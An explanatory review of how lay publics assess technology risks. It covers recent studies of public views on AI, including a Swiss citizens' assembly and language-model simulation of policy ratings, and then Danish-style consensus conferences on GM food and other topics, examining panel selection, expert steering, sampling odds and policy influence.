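The risks that participants chose as most relevant fell into five groups: misuse and weak governance, inaccurate results, loss of rights, economic harm and environmental harm. All five are familiar to experts, partly because the participants received expert-checked reading material before the event and cards with criticisms from the academic literature during it. The cards probably improved the discussion, but they also make the overlap with expert lists weak evidence that people in six countries would choose the same risks unaided.

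### A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who study a subject and make recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days in an assembly on AI, organised by the University of Geneva and the EPFL AI Center, which is part of the federal technical university in Lausanne. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out their 20 proposals along with a survey of 734 people from the same region, so readers can compare quick answers with considered ones.

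The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered the questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting helped somewhat, reducing the share of people with a degree from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 37.5 per cent of the final group.

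The survey asked how concerned people were about six problems. It also asked them to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy from a list of six.

| Subject | Very or extremely concerned | Share of all answers on policy priorities | What the assembly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | Not on the list | Proposed a federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Not on the list | Proposed a label to certify human work |
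| Privacy | 65% | 36.4% | Included data protection in one of its five issues |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | 21.3% | Asked for limits on autonomous decisions in the preamble, with no specific proposal |
| Job losses | 59% | 9.1% | Made work one of its five issues |
| Equal access | Not asked | 5.2% | Made access and education one of its five issues |

Work and access ranked near the bottom of the survey's priorities, but the assembly made each a main issue. Uncontrollable AI drew more than a fifth of the survey's answers on priorities, but the assembly included it only in the preamble, where the members called AI a "good servant, bad master".

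Some of the shift from dramatic risks to everyday ones comes from differences in the questions, so deliberation does not explain all of it. Most respondents were already very concerned about job losses, but they could choose only two priorities, and many chose privacy. The assembly could keep five issues and merged related ones, so it could include work without dropping privacy. Each issue then went to its own working group, so the number of proposals on a subject is a poor measure of how much the members cared about it.

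The people also differed, since those who spend two weekends discussing AI are not representative of those who fill in a form. And the members had heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, who gave the introductory talk and spoke again at the hearings on the second day. Two members of the Swiss parliament also spoke about digital sovereignty, data security and regulation.

One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, and it names the Lausanne university among its examples. The organiser therefore stands to gain from a recommendation by the assembly it hosted and partly paid for. The members may well have reached it independently. In the survey, before any talks, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies. The members also gave the centre 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But people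 who hear mostly from one institution cannot easily notice what it left out, so a second assembly under another host would be a better check than their scores.

### Who should act

Opinions about responsibility vary more clearly than the lists of risks do. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Americans short stories about harms from generative AI in the media, such as manipulation, unemployment and addiction. After each story, participants named people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that no policy could carry out, such as families holding interventions for addicted relatives, which left 228 pairs of an actor and an action.

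Another 86 Americans then rated the pairs by agreement and priority. The government came up most often in the first group's ideas but did much worse among the pairs that the second group put highest:

| Actor | Share of the 228 ideas | Share of the top-rated ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

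A top-rated idea is one of the five highest priorities for one of the ten harms. Schools rose because raters liked the idea of teaching children to question what AI produces. Government fell partly because bans and strict limits, which in many cases only a government can impose, were consistently among the lowest-rated ideas.

The EU's AI Act mostly puts duties on companies that supply or use AI systems. The American participants spread responsibility more widely, to schools, to public health officials for addiction, and to unions for unemployment. One highly rated idea was that unions should force employers to follow fair practice when they lay people off because of AI. The study had no expert group, so this compares the participants' views with existing law, and a panel of trade unionists or teachers might have given similar answers.

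People in different countries gave different answers about who should be responsible for AI. In the Swiss survey, 31 per cent thought their own government should have the main responsibility for governing it, 6 per cent chose technology companies and 27 per cent did not know. In the six-country dialogues, more than nine in ten participants wanted legally binding rules. When asked whom they would trust to make AI safe, Nigerian and Bolivian participants also put the responsibility on the companies that develop it. Ullstein and colleagues found that the government was among the three most trusted institutions in every country they studied except Bolivia and Mexico. An international body that asked only Swiss or German citizens could easily conclude that people everywhere trust the state.

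Occupation seems to matter too, though this is less certain. Among the people Kieslich and colleagues recruited, technologists wrote stories with technical remedies, such as automatic fact-checkers, far more often than the others did. Asked whether the EU's planned duty to disclose AI content would help, 11 of 38 content creators said it would do nothing, against 7 of 39 technologists and 5 of 33 consumers. People who work in newsrooms may have good reason to doubt it, but if all three groups held the same view, samples of this size would still show differences at least this large about three times in ten.

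### Letting a language model rate for the public

Asking people to rate policies takes time and money, and a ministry may want to compare thousands of combinations. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to extend lay ratings to combinations that no person had rated. They took policy ideas about political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism from the earlier survey. For each combination, a model rewrote a story about the harm as if the policies were in force, and a model tuned to match human ratings then scored how bad the harm still was.

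The program looked for the combination with the highest score on

$$F=\alpha M-\beta C+\gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the predicted reduction in harm, $C$ is the cost according to experts and $D$ is public support. The three weights, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, express how much each consideration should count. Public support for an idea is its average priority (1 to 3) times its average agreement (1 to 7). "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories" scored 2.82 × 7, or 19.7. Legal action by the government against news organisations that spread fake news scored 2.4 × 5.8, or 13.9. The researchers put the three quantities on a common scale before adding them up.

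With equal weights, the program usually picked a single cheap and popular policy. When only the reduction in harm counted, it picked 11 policies on average. The result therefore depends largely on the weights. Choosing them is a political decision, but the method at least requires whoever makes it to write it down.

Public support affected the program's choices less than expert judgement did. When the researchers set the weight of public support to zero and split the rest between harm and cost, the program still chose policies from near the top of the public's list. Four experts, who were also the researchers, rated the cost of each idea. Whenever cost had any weight, the program dropped every idea that even one of them thought illegal or technically impossible. For political manipulation, this removed 9 of the public's 31 ideas. One was the legal action over fake news, which would threaten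 press freedom. Another was labelling every AI-generated post on social media, which the experts thought was beyond current technology.

Giving each of four people a veto is a strong form of expert control, though most people would want somebody to check for threats to press freedom. All four come from Europe or the United States. The researchers recommend that a government use a wider panel of experts and a representative sample of the public.

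The model did fairly well at rating severity. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average ratings of 109 new participants, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did somewhat worse on how many people a harm would affect and how plausible the story was. The participants were Americans, half of them white and half people of colour, and their ratings did not differ significantly by gender, race or age. This is evidence against the idea that a more varied panel always changes the ranking, although a sample of this size would miss small differences.

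However, average ratings can hide a lot of disagreement. In an earlier and larger set of ratings, with six or seven people per story, agreement between individuals was close to zero (0.07 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). A model that predicts a story's average rating does not show an official who disagreed or why. It also cannot add a risk to the list, because it only rates stories that someone has already chosen to write.

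### How much the question decides

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper experiment than the other studies here. The researchers randomly assigned 960 Americans to one of 24 everyday situations involving a fictional chatbot. Half read only about the situation and said what might go wrong, while the other half also read what did go wrong. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

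Two of the situations show the chatbot failing at common sense. In one, it tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K. In the other, it suggests a recipe with nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy. People who read the first mentioned wasted time and false beliefs, while people who read the second mentioned bodily injury. People were assigned a situation at random, so the situation must account for most of the difference.

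The answers differed again when participants gave their general opinion of AI's impact, before they saw any situation. Those who mentioned harms mostly named job losses, the loss of creativity and critical thinking, and damage to the environment. The same sample would therefore seem most concerned about society or about personal safety depending on the question. Most of the studies above asked different people different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in their results is due to who was asked.

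The stories used in both studies by Barnett and colleagues raise a related problem. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used a language model to write them, telling it to depict a negative impact in the United States in 2029 and to leave out any possible solution. That is a sensible way to get people to think about remedies but a poor way to find out how worried they are. The researchers had also chosen the harms beforehand. They ranked candidates by lay ratings, and then one researcher, an expert in regulation, replaced three of the top ten with others that seemed easier to address through policy.

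People's views of AI risk can also change during an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people at a Harvard event on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The 25 people from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64, before or after. The attendees had chosen to come and already put the risk at about even, so their answers cannot be generalised to other people. With no comparison group, the rise could have come from the speakers, the other attendees or answering the same question twice. Other deliberative events have the same problem, including the assembly in Lausanne, whose members ended up with a more favourable view of AI.

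Researchers could run a cleaner test by recruiting specialists and lay people in several countries at the same time, then randomly giving half of each group a blank page and the other half the experts' list of risks. The blank pages would show whether lay people name risks that specialists do not, and the list would show whether the two groups rank the same risks differently. Comparing the two halves would show how much the list itself affects people's answers. None of the studies here did all of this.

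### People the online panels miss

Most of the American and European studies recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It is quick and fairly cheap, but it reaches people who are comfortable online. Of the 960 participants in the study by Li and colleagues, 93 per cent used generative AI and 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey found that 34 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The title of the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted enthusiasts.

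Whether people use generative AI affects which problems they notice. Participants most often raised faults visible in its output, such as invented facts and poor writing. They seldom mentioned how companies collect training data, and those who did were more often non-users, one of whom described generative AI as built on theft. If nearly all participants are users, they will rank that complaint low, even if the researchers carefully balance the sample by age, sex and ethnicity.

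The people missing from such samples are also the most exposed to harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of reported incidents, found that most of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to use the system, such as the subjects of fake images, while users faced relatively little risk.

The European story-writers also came from Prolific. They were 30 to 35 years old on average, about nine in ten were white, seven in ten had a degree, and all spoke fluent English. Oluwatuyi and colleagues reached very different people by going through an organisation that had worked in Ocean View since 1988 and by paying participants partly in mobile airtime. This introduced its own bias, because the organisation's leaders invited people they already knew. But people who can't afford a data connection won't see a notice on Prolific, and their first complaint about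 AI may well be its price.

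## Consensus conferences: choosing the lay panel and the influence of experts

Online studies reach many people for a few minutes each, while a consensus conference brings together about 15 lay people for up to eight days spread over about three months. They question experts in public and then write a joint report. Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, when many Danes were uneasy about nuclear power and other new technologies, and the board ran its first conference, on gene technology, in 1987. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the idea to American meetings of the late 1970s at which experts assessed medical technologies. In the Danish version, citizens made the assessment and experts answered their questions.

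Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, counted 18 consensus conferences in Denmark and at least 19 elsewhere by the end of 1999. Ten of those 19 dealt with genetically modified (GM) crops and food, so several countries put roughly the same question to lay panels within a few years.

### The procedure, and who can steer it

The organisers choose a topic before they recruit a panel. In Denmark the board invited suggestions, and for 2002 it received 172 and took up six, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The choice can keep a subject away from the public. When Swiss organisers first tried the Danish model in 1998, they chose electricity, largely because they thought GM organisms too sensitive.

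The organisers also appoint a planning committee. In Denmark it has six to eight specialists in different aspects of the topic, to keep the disciplines in balance. A science journalist usually writes the briefing material and the committee approves it. The committee also draws up the list of experts whom the panel can call. So before the panel meets, experts have decided what its members will read first and whom they can question.

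The Danish board recruited its panels through newspaper advertisements. It chose a mix of people from the applicants and tried to exclude anyone who was secretly an expert. Organisers in other countries have invited people at random and then balanced the group by characteristics such as sex.

The panel meets for two preparatory weekends, when its members learn about the topic, get to know each other, write the questions for the conference and choose experts from the committee's list. Writing the questions is their best chance to change what the conference discusses. They have less freedom in choosing experts, because people who have known a field for a few weeks can't easily tell who is missing from a list. Hendriks notes that panels find this step difficult and that organisers usually help.

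The public conference lasts three or four days. The experts answer the panel's questions in front of an audience and the press, and the panel withdraws from time to time to decide what to ask next. The panel then has about a day to write its report, with help from a facilitator who is not an expert on the topic. At some conferences the experts may reply to the report, and the panel can then revise it. The final version goes to parliament and the media.

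### Who volunteers and who gets a seat

More than 350 people from across Western Canada volunteered for a conference on food biotechnology in Calgary in March 1999, according to Health Canada. Fifteen got a place. The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, put the number of applicants at about 300 and described the panel as students, farmers, teachers, engineers, a grocer, a mechanic and a postal worker. Britain's first panel, which discussed plant biotechnology in 1994, had 16 members. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* mentions a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a school student among them. An Australian panel of 14 in 1999 included a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader.

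The organisers clearly tried to mix occupations. Hendriks reports that evaluations of consensus conferences and a related German method found that participants roughly matched the local population in sex, age, education, occupation and household size. Interest in the subject is harder to balance. With at least 20 applicants for every seat, the Calgary organisers could have assembled almost any mix of jobs and ages, but only from people who wanted to spend several weekends discussing food biotechnology.

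The French organisers of a 1998 conference on GM food avoided volunteers because they thought advertisements would attract "submarines", people secretly working for pressure groups. Instead, they had a marketing agency find average citizens with no personal interest in the subject. This creates a different bias, since it leaves out the people with most at stake, and somebody has to decide what an average citizen is. Environmental groups distrusted the agency because they could not find out what criteria it would use.

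### How often a small panel misses a small group

A random draw would remove the organisers' discretion but not the problem of size. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, each draw misses it with probability $1-p$, so a panel of $n$ people contains nobody from the group with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the chance that a randomly drawn panel of 15 includes none of its members is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46 per cent. The table compares a panel of 15 with one of 40, the size of the Swiss assembly on AI in Lausanne.

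| Group's share of the population | Chance that 15 people include nobody from it | Chance that 40 people include nobody from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 67% |
| 5% | 46% | 13% |
| 10% | 21% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.01% |

Most countries have several small groups. If five groups each make up 5 per cent of the population, a random panel of 15 will include at least one member of each only about 3 per cent of the time. The formula also applies only if everybody drawn takes part. If members of a 5 per cent group are half as likely to volunteer as other people, they make up only 2.6 per cent of the volunteers, and a random panel of 15 volunteers will include none of them 68 per cent of the time.

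A quota solves part of this by guaranteeing that a group has somebody on the panel. But on a panel of 15, reserving a seat for each of those five groups uses a third of the seats for a quarter of the population, before accounting for region, age or income, though some people can fill several quotas at once. Quotas also work only for characteristics that organisers ask about, and they can't correct for differences between people who apply and people who don't. One person also can't show how much opinion varies within a group.

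Even with quotas, a lay panel is too small to measure public opinion reliably. If 40 per cent of a country opposes a technology, opponents will be the majority on about 21 per cent of random panels of 15.

### Diversity as the aim

Defenders of the method, such as Hendriks, reply that the aim is a demographically diverse group, and that nobody expects a consensus conference to be statistically representative. People in a mixed group are more likely to hear objections they had not thought of, and less likely to reinforce what they already believed.

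The arithmetic partly supports this reply. A random panel of 15 will nearly always include someone who holds a view shared by one person in five, but it will miss a concern shared by only one in twenty almost half the time. Consensus conferences are therefore good at bringing out common objections but unreliable for the concerns of small minorities, which experts from the majority are probably more likely to have overlooked.

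In Denmark the lay person's standing rested on a cultural tradition rather than on sampling. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, connect it with N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who thought that ordinary people, especially farmers, understood community life better than the learned did. In this tradition a lay person can speak for the good of the whole country, while an expert is loyal to a field. Horst and Irwin add that the idea depends on a shared national identity and can seem exclusionary to people from other cultures. A panel of 15 often leaves these people out.

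Planning cells can involve more citizens than consensus conferences at an affordable cost, but they give those citizens less control. Peter Dienel developed the method in Germany in the 1970s. In each cell, about 25 randomly chosen people spend four days on a policy problem, and one project usually runs many cells. A Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002 involved 425 people in 18 cells. A random group of that size would include about 21 members of a 5 per cent minority. Hendriks estimates that a project with about 200 people costs $180,000 to $240,000, against $70,000 to $200,000 for a consensus conference. But the sponsor and organisers of planning cells fix the topics and speakers in advance, and the organisers combine the results into one report.

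### Putting a price on the environment in Denmark

*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) studied a Danish conference of May 2003 on environmental economics, which puts prices on environmental costs and benefits so that officials can compare them. The government already favoured the method. It had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute to apply the method under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician known for disputing environmentalists' claims.

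Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training, and seven of those specialised in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a politician, a sociologist, a representative of a conservation group and a member of the national ethics council. No expert came from ecological economics, a rival school, although Denmark had several ecological economists, including one with an international reputation. Blok accepts that nobody can know whether including them would have changed the result.

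The economists did badly even though there were many of them. The panel accepted that their method was useful under certain conditions, but complained about its uncertainties, its narrow view of human beings and the disagreements among economists. The project's coordinator said that panel members had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to them. Some economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen to them.

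The most influential witness was probably the sociologist. She had worked with the surveys that economists use to find out what people would pay for nature, so they could not dismiss her as an outsider. Parts of her talk, on ethics and on the difference between people as consumers and people as citizens, reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report. She also proposed a zero discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3 per cent, a benefit worth 100 in fifty years counts as about 23 today. Her proposal drew the economists into an argument in front of the panel, which noted their disagreement in its report.

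The panel took over an expert's wording, so experts clearly influenced it, but this expert was a sociologist who criticised the method the government wanted to use. Counting the experts from each discipline would not have predicted this. Nobody recorded the panel's private discussions, so Blok relied on the documents, the public sessions and an interview with the coordinator. The sociologist may have changed the members' minds, or she may have found good words for what they already thought.

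Blok sees clearer steering in the briefing material, which opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. He thinks this is an important reason why the panel answered "yes, but" instead of no. He may be right, but panels with other briefings have also given a conditional yes, which Marris and Joly describe as the typical result of consensus conferences. Either organisers everywhere make outright rejection look unrealistic, or lay people who have to write a joint report tend to end up with a list of conditions.

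### GM food in France

The French conference of June 1998 was more tightly controlled, as Marris and Joly describe. The government asked a parliamentary technology office to run it, and the office put Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a biochemist and member of parliament for the governing party, in charge. All seven members of the steering committee were academics or researchers. Four were already advising Le Déaut on his own inquiry into GM crops, and three of those were biologists. Environmental groups, farmers and companies had no seat. The organisers also dropped the hearing of interested parties that the Danish board recommends.

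Le Déaut's inquiry supplied much of the content. The committee sent the lecturers for the preparatory weekends a list of themes to cover, "even if they seem to you unimportant or complex". The themes came from Le Déaut's private interviews with experts, and the panel then had to choose its witnesses from people he had already heard.

The organisers treated university professors and other public-sector scientists as neutral. They planned for these lecturers to provide facts at the weekends and for the argument to begin at the public conference. Several environmental groups objected that no lecturer could be neutral and that the panel should hear conflicting accounts from the start. Some refused to take part.

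The panel members interrupted their lecturers and the 27 experts at the conference, and brought them back to the points the panel wanted to discuss. One newspaper called them discourteous in a headline. They also paid little attention to the claim, popular with biotechnology companies, that the world needs GM crops to feed itself.

Even so, most of their recommendations were close to what the government had announced seven months earlier, such as better labelling and a role for the public in regulation. The conference hardly discussed patents, which had been central to the debate in many other countries, and the report did not mention them. At Calgary the following year, by contrast, one of the experts was an industry representative who defended the right to patent living organisms.

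The French panel also asked for more state funding of research, so that science would be independent of multinational companies. Public-sector scientists had argued for this at both the preparatory sessions and the conference. The panel may have had good reasons for its request, but some of the people who had informed it stood to gain from its recommendations, as with the Swiss assembly on AI.

### Britain's panel and its critics

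The Science Museum in London and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public funder of biology research, organised the British conference of 1994. Times Higher Education reported at the time that the panel prepared seven key questions over two weekends and then debated them with experts for three days. Campaign groups accused the organisers of being part of the biotechnology lobby. In response, the panel sent everyone connected with the steering committee, including its own facilitator, out of the room while it wrote the report.

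Sending the organisers out kept them from influencing the drafting, but it could not change the evidence the panel had already heard. The Open University judged the result informative but found nothing particularly innovative in it.

The sociologist Derrick Purdue asked who decided who took part in the British conference, what the issues were and what counted as relevant knowledge. Marris and Joly group him with critics who argue that consensus conferences reinforce the line between experts and lay people and so make non-scientific arguments look less legitimate. Blok cites Purdue's 1999 work when he argues that citizens judge experts partly by their employer, manner and speaking skill. This is hard to avoid because lay people seldom have time to check an expert's claims, but it gives an advantage to experts who speak well.

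### Three conferences in one month

Denmark, Canada and Australia each ran a conference on food biotechnology in March 1999, with panels of 14, 15 and 14 people. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001), in *Publics at the technology table*, compared them and concluded that the model "travels well", meaning that it works in different national and cultural settings. The Danish conference of 2003 shows that the model can work in this sense while experts have a good deal of influence.

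Panels could hear a wide range of speakers. At Calgary, besides the industry representative, the panel heard a dietitian who preferred organic food from local farmers. The Australian panel heard academics and the biotechnology company Monsanto. newDemocracy, an Australian organisation, records that this panel wanted no new commercial releases of GM food, and no unlabelled imports, until the country had an independent gene technology office. In France only part of the panel had wanted a moratorium. The panels differed in their speakers, their organisers and the state of the national debate, so these results can't show which of the three made the Australians stricter.

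Countries also differ in what they think a lay panel is for. *Democracy at its best?* (Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe, 2007) includes models of democracy and the standing of lay and expert knowledge in its comparison of countries. In the Danish tradition that Horst and Irwin describe, lay people have a wisdom that experts lack. The French office repeatedly stressed that its panel did not represent the population and that only elected members could legitimately advise the government. It saw the conference mostly as a way to educate the public, so it had little reason to worry that the lecturers came from one side.

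### What the panels added

The panels seldom named a danger that experts had never thought of. More often they shifted the discussion from whether a technology is safe to who is responsible if it causes harm. The French panel asked for new laws on liability for any harm from GM crops, an issue that had had little influence on the French debate. An expert may have raised it earlier, so this is evidence that the panel gave the issue higher priority, not that it discovered it.

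In Denmark in 2003, the economists treated the discount rate as a technical question. The citizens worried that officials and their advisers could privately choose a rate that gave the answer they wanted. They asked for an agreed rate, and for specialists from other disciplines to check the economists' work. They did not ask for lay people to help with the checking, which suggests that they did not simply distrust experts.

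At a 2001 German conference on genetic testing, all eleven women on the panel opposed allowing tests on embryos before implantation, and all but one of the men supported it. Hendriks notes that this difference between the sexes had not shown up in expert committees or in the wider debate. A panel with two or three women might have missed it, and a report limited to what everyone agreed on would have left it out.

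### Pressure towards consensus

Organisers interpret "consensus" in different ways. Health Canada distinguishes an absolute consensus, which must satisfy every dissenter, from a general one, in which the report notes disagreements. The Danish board told panels in its guidelines to seek as much agreement as they could and to allow minority opinions only where views differed greatly. Perko (2025), assessing the Danish model, stresses that its consensus does not come from a majority vote or negotiation.

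The sampling formula also shows how hard unanimity is to reach. If 95 per cent of a country would accept a proposal, the chance that a random panel of 15 contains no objectors, and so supports it unanimously, is again 46 per cent. If 90 per cent would accept it, the chance is 21 per cent. Real panels agree on more than this, because discussion changes minds and people often sign up to things they can merely live with. But the points that survive most easily are those that few people would oppose, such as clearer labels, more research and better information. This may be one reason why so many reports give qualified approval.

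The Danish rule is less strict than requiring unanimity, so a panel that split like the German one could presumably record its disagreement. A single member alone in a concern would have a weaker case for a minority opinion. This makes the sampling problem worse, because a random panel of 15 has a 46 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, and a 37 per cent chance of including exactly one person from it.

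French organisers and campaigners agreed that the name "consensus conference" would suggest manipulation, so they called theirs a citizens' conference. But their facilitator gave the panel essentially the same instructions as the Danish board did. The panel still recorded a disagreement, writing that part of the group favoured a moratorium until the government met certain conditions. Campaigners later quoted the call for a moratorium without the conditions.

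Horst and Irwin don't reject the search for agreement, but they discuss critics who fear a "false consensus" that hides real conflict. They report that Denmark's Council of Ethics, a committee of experts, also found it hard to agree on controversial questions and often published its disagreements. If experts with years to talk struggle to agree, unanimity among 15 lay people after one night of drafting should make a reader a little suspicious. Blok would rather treat consensus conferences as "expert dissent conferences", valuable because citizens see experts disagree in public. Since the purpose of foresight is to find out what might go wrong, a report is more useful if it includes objections held by only one or two members.

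### How far to trust the evidence

In 2000, Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging methods of public participation. Five concern whether the public is likely to accept the process: representative participants, independence from sponsors, early involvement, transparency and influence on policy. The other four concern how well the process is run: a clear task, structured decision-making, value for money, and access to resources such as information and time.

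By these standards the French conference was weak. The government announced it in the same press release that authorised farmers to grow a GM maize, so the panel met only after that decision. The organisers had six months instead of the usual twelve. Le Déaut at first planned to keep the names of the steering committee and lecturers secret, and he released the videotapes only afterwards. The Danish conference of 2003 did better on independence and time, but its panel was still small and it had little influence on policy. None of the criteria covers whether the panel could reject the question it was given.

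Marris and Joly observed in 1999 that people closely involved in organising or promoting consensus conferences had written most of the analyses of them. These analysts had a reason to judge the conferences favourably, while outsiders could criticise more freely but saw less of the process. The French office refused to commission an official evaluation, so Marris and Joly worked largely from interviews, documents and the public record. Their accounts and Blok's are good evidence of how organisers and experts can steer a panel, but much weaker evidence of how far the steering changed its conclusions.

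To measure the influence of the briefing or the choice of experts, researchers would have to give several panels the same question and vary one or the other. Planning cells would suit such a test because a single project already runs several groups in parallel. But their organisers have had a different aim, and they give every cell in a project the same programme.

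## What parliaments and governments did with the panels' conclusions

A consensus conference ends with a report that nobody has to act on. In Denmark, people expect parliament and the parties to respond to it, but no law requires them to. Governments are under even less pressure to respond to most other lay panels, but some of those panels' conclusions still influence policy.

Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, list eight ways in which a panel can influence politics. The paper covers several formats besides consensus conferences, such as citizens' juries, in which a small group hears witnesses and advises a public body, and deliberative polls, in which 250 to 500 people answer the same survey before and after discussing a subject. Goodin and Dryzek looked for successes, so their cases show that panels can influence politics but not how often they do.

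### Routes from a panel to a decision

A panel's conclusions influence policy most directly when the government commits itself to a response before it knows what they will be. In 2004, 160 randomly chosen residents of British Columbia reviewed the province's electoral system. The government had promised to put any change they proposed to a referendum. The panel held 50 public hearings, received 1,600 written submissions and proposed a system in which voters rank the candidates. Almost 58 per cent of voters supported it in May 2005, just short of the 60 per cent it needed, so the province kept its existing system.

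Governments rarely make such a promise. Usually a panel gives advice and politicians use what they like. After the Danish conferences of the late 1980s, parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the first state biotechnology programme and banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices. Goodin and Dryzek accept that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive. By contrast, the Australian state of New South Wales paid for a citizens' jury on deposits for drinks containers, although its premier had reportedly assured the drinks industry that, whatever the jury said, he would not legislate.

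A panel can also change a public debate. Australians had hardly discussed GM food before their conference of March 1999. The conference drew heavy press coverage, and legislators later cited it. The biotechnology company Monsanto sent a representative who treated the panel members as if they needed reassurance. They were so hostile to him that he listened to their report from the balcony instead of his reserved seat. According to Goodin and Dryzek, Monsanto then began to take public scepticism more seriously. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk changed its research plans after a 1992 panel objected to engineering farm animals to withstand harsh conditions but supported genetic engineering against incurable diseases. These effects on companies may matter more than a minor change in the law, but they count as uptake only if they also reach officials.

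Sometimes a panel's conclusions show that the public will not accept a plan. In 2003, Britain's government ran a national debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?", with about 675 open meetings and ten small groups that each met for two days. Supporters of GM crops in the government had hoped for an endorsement, but participants were uneasy and became more so as they discussed the subject. The government kept its policy of assessing each crop separately. Goodin and Dryzek count this as influence because ministers had wanted to go further. That is plausible, but it is hard to know whether ministers would have dropped their plans anyway.

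Panels can also help officials resolve disputes. In 1999 the health authority in Leicester, England, proposed dedicating Glenfield, one of the city's three hospitals, to planned care, such as rehabilitation, and moving some of its acute services elsewhere. Local people had recently raised money for a heart unit and breast care services there, and 150,000 signed a petition against the plan. A citizens' jury met for four days in March 2000 and agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care, but chose the General instead of Glenfield. The authority accepted its choice. "If we hadn't done that Jury, we would not have got through," one health administrator said. A government can also misuse a panel to win support for a policy it has already chosen, and people who suspect this may trust the government less than before.

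Taking part can also give people the confidence to press their case elsewhere. In Horry County, South Carolina, people discussed what residents wanted from their schools at a series of public meetings and in a 50-person panel. When the county later proposed a tax exemption for developers that would have cost the schools money, the school district sued. Its officials said they could not have done so without the support the discussions had built.

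The evidence is weaker for the last two routes, which are oversight and resistance to co-option. Oversight means that citizens make officials account for their work, and resistance to co-option means that a government fails to use a process to quieten its opponents. Goodin and Dryzek's example of oversight is a series of regular meetings between police and residents in Chicago. Their example of resistance to co-option is a scientific panel on logging in British Columbia that included indigenous representatives. Neither was a lay panel by their own definition, since the Chicago meetings were open to anybody and the logging panel consisted of experts and interested parties. Consensus conferences also meet only once, and Goodin and Dryzek write that ongoing or recurring panels would provide the best oversight, though any lay panel provides some when it hears officials and their critics.

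### What Danish politicians reported

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, looked back at 13 of the 16 conferences he counted in Denmark. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament, who received the conference reports, by post and interviewed some of them in depth. He also used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. He distinguished reports that led to laws or official guidelines from reports that were useful in party discussions or parliamentary debates.

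Joss found that a law followed the 1989 conference on human genome research, and that the conferences influenced debate within parties and in parliament. He concluded that participation assists political decision-making but does not replace it.

This is better evidence than a list of successes, because it covers most of the Danish conferences, including those that had no effect. Its weakness is that it relies on politicians' memories. A member who remembers a report as useful may have used it to defend a view she already held, and members who liked the conferences may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. The poll measured whether people had heard of the conferences, which is necessary for influencing public debate but does not show that anyone's opinion changed.

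### An American panel with no effect on policy

Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, studied a conference on telecommunications and democracy that 15 residents of the Boston area held in April 1997. He and his students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including 14 of the 15 panel members and nearly all the experts and organisers. He looked for effects on four groups:

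| Who might have changed | What the interviews found |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers and regulators, in their decisions | Nobody could name any effect |
| Officials and other influential people, in their thinking | Very little on telecommunications; some interest in holding more panels |
| Experts and organisers | 3 of 20 learned something about telecommunications, 11 of 20 about citizen participation |
| Panel members | 9 of 14 learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications; 4 of 14 felt more able to influence policy |

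The organisers had mainly wanted to test whether the method would work in the United States. But Guston also found practical reasons for the lack of effect. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the regulations still to come were much more detailed than anything in the panel's report. Panel members had heard about the issues coming up for decision but, according to the project manager, chose not to address them. The freedom to set its own agenda, usually an advantage for a panel, made this one less useful to officials.

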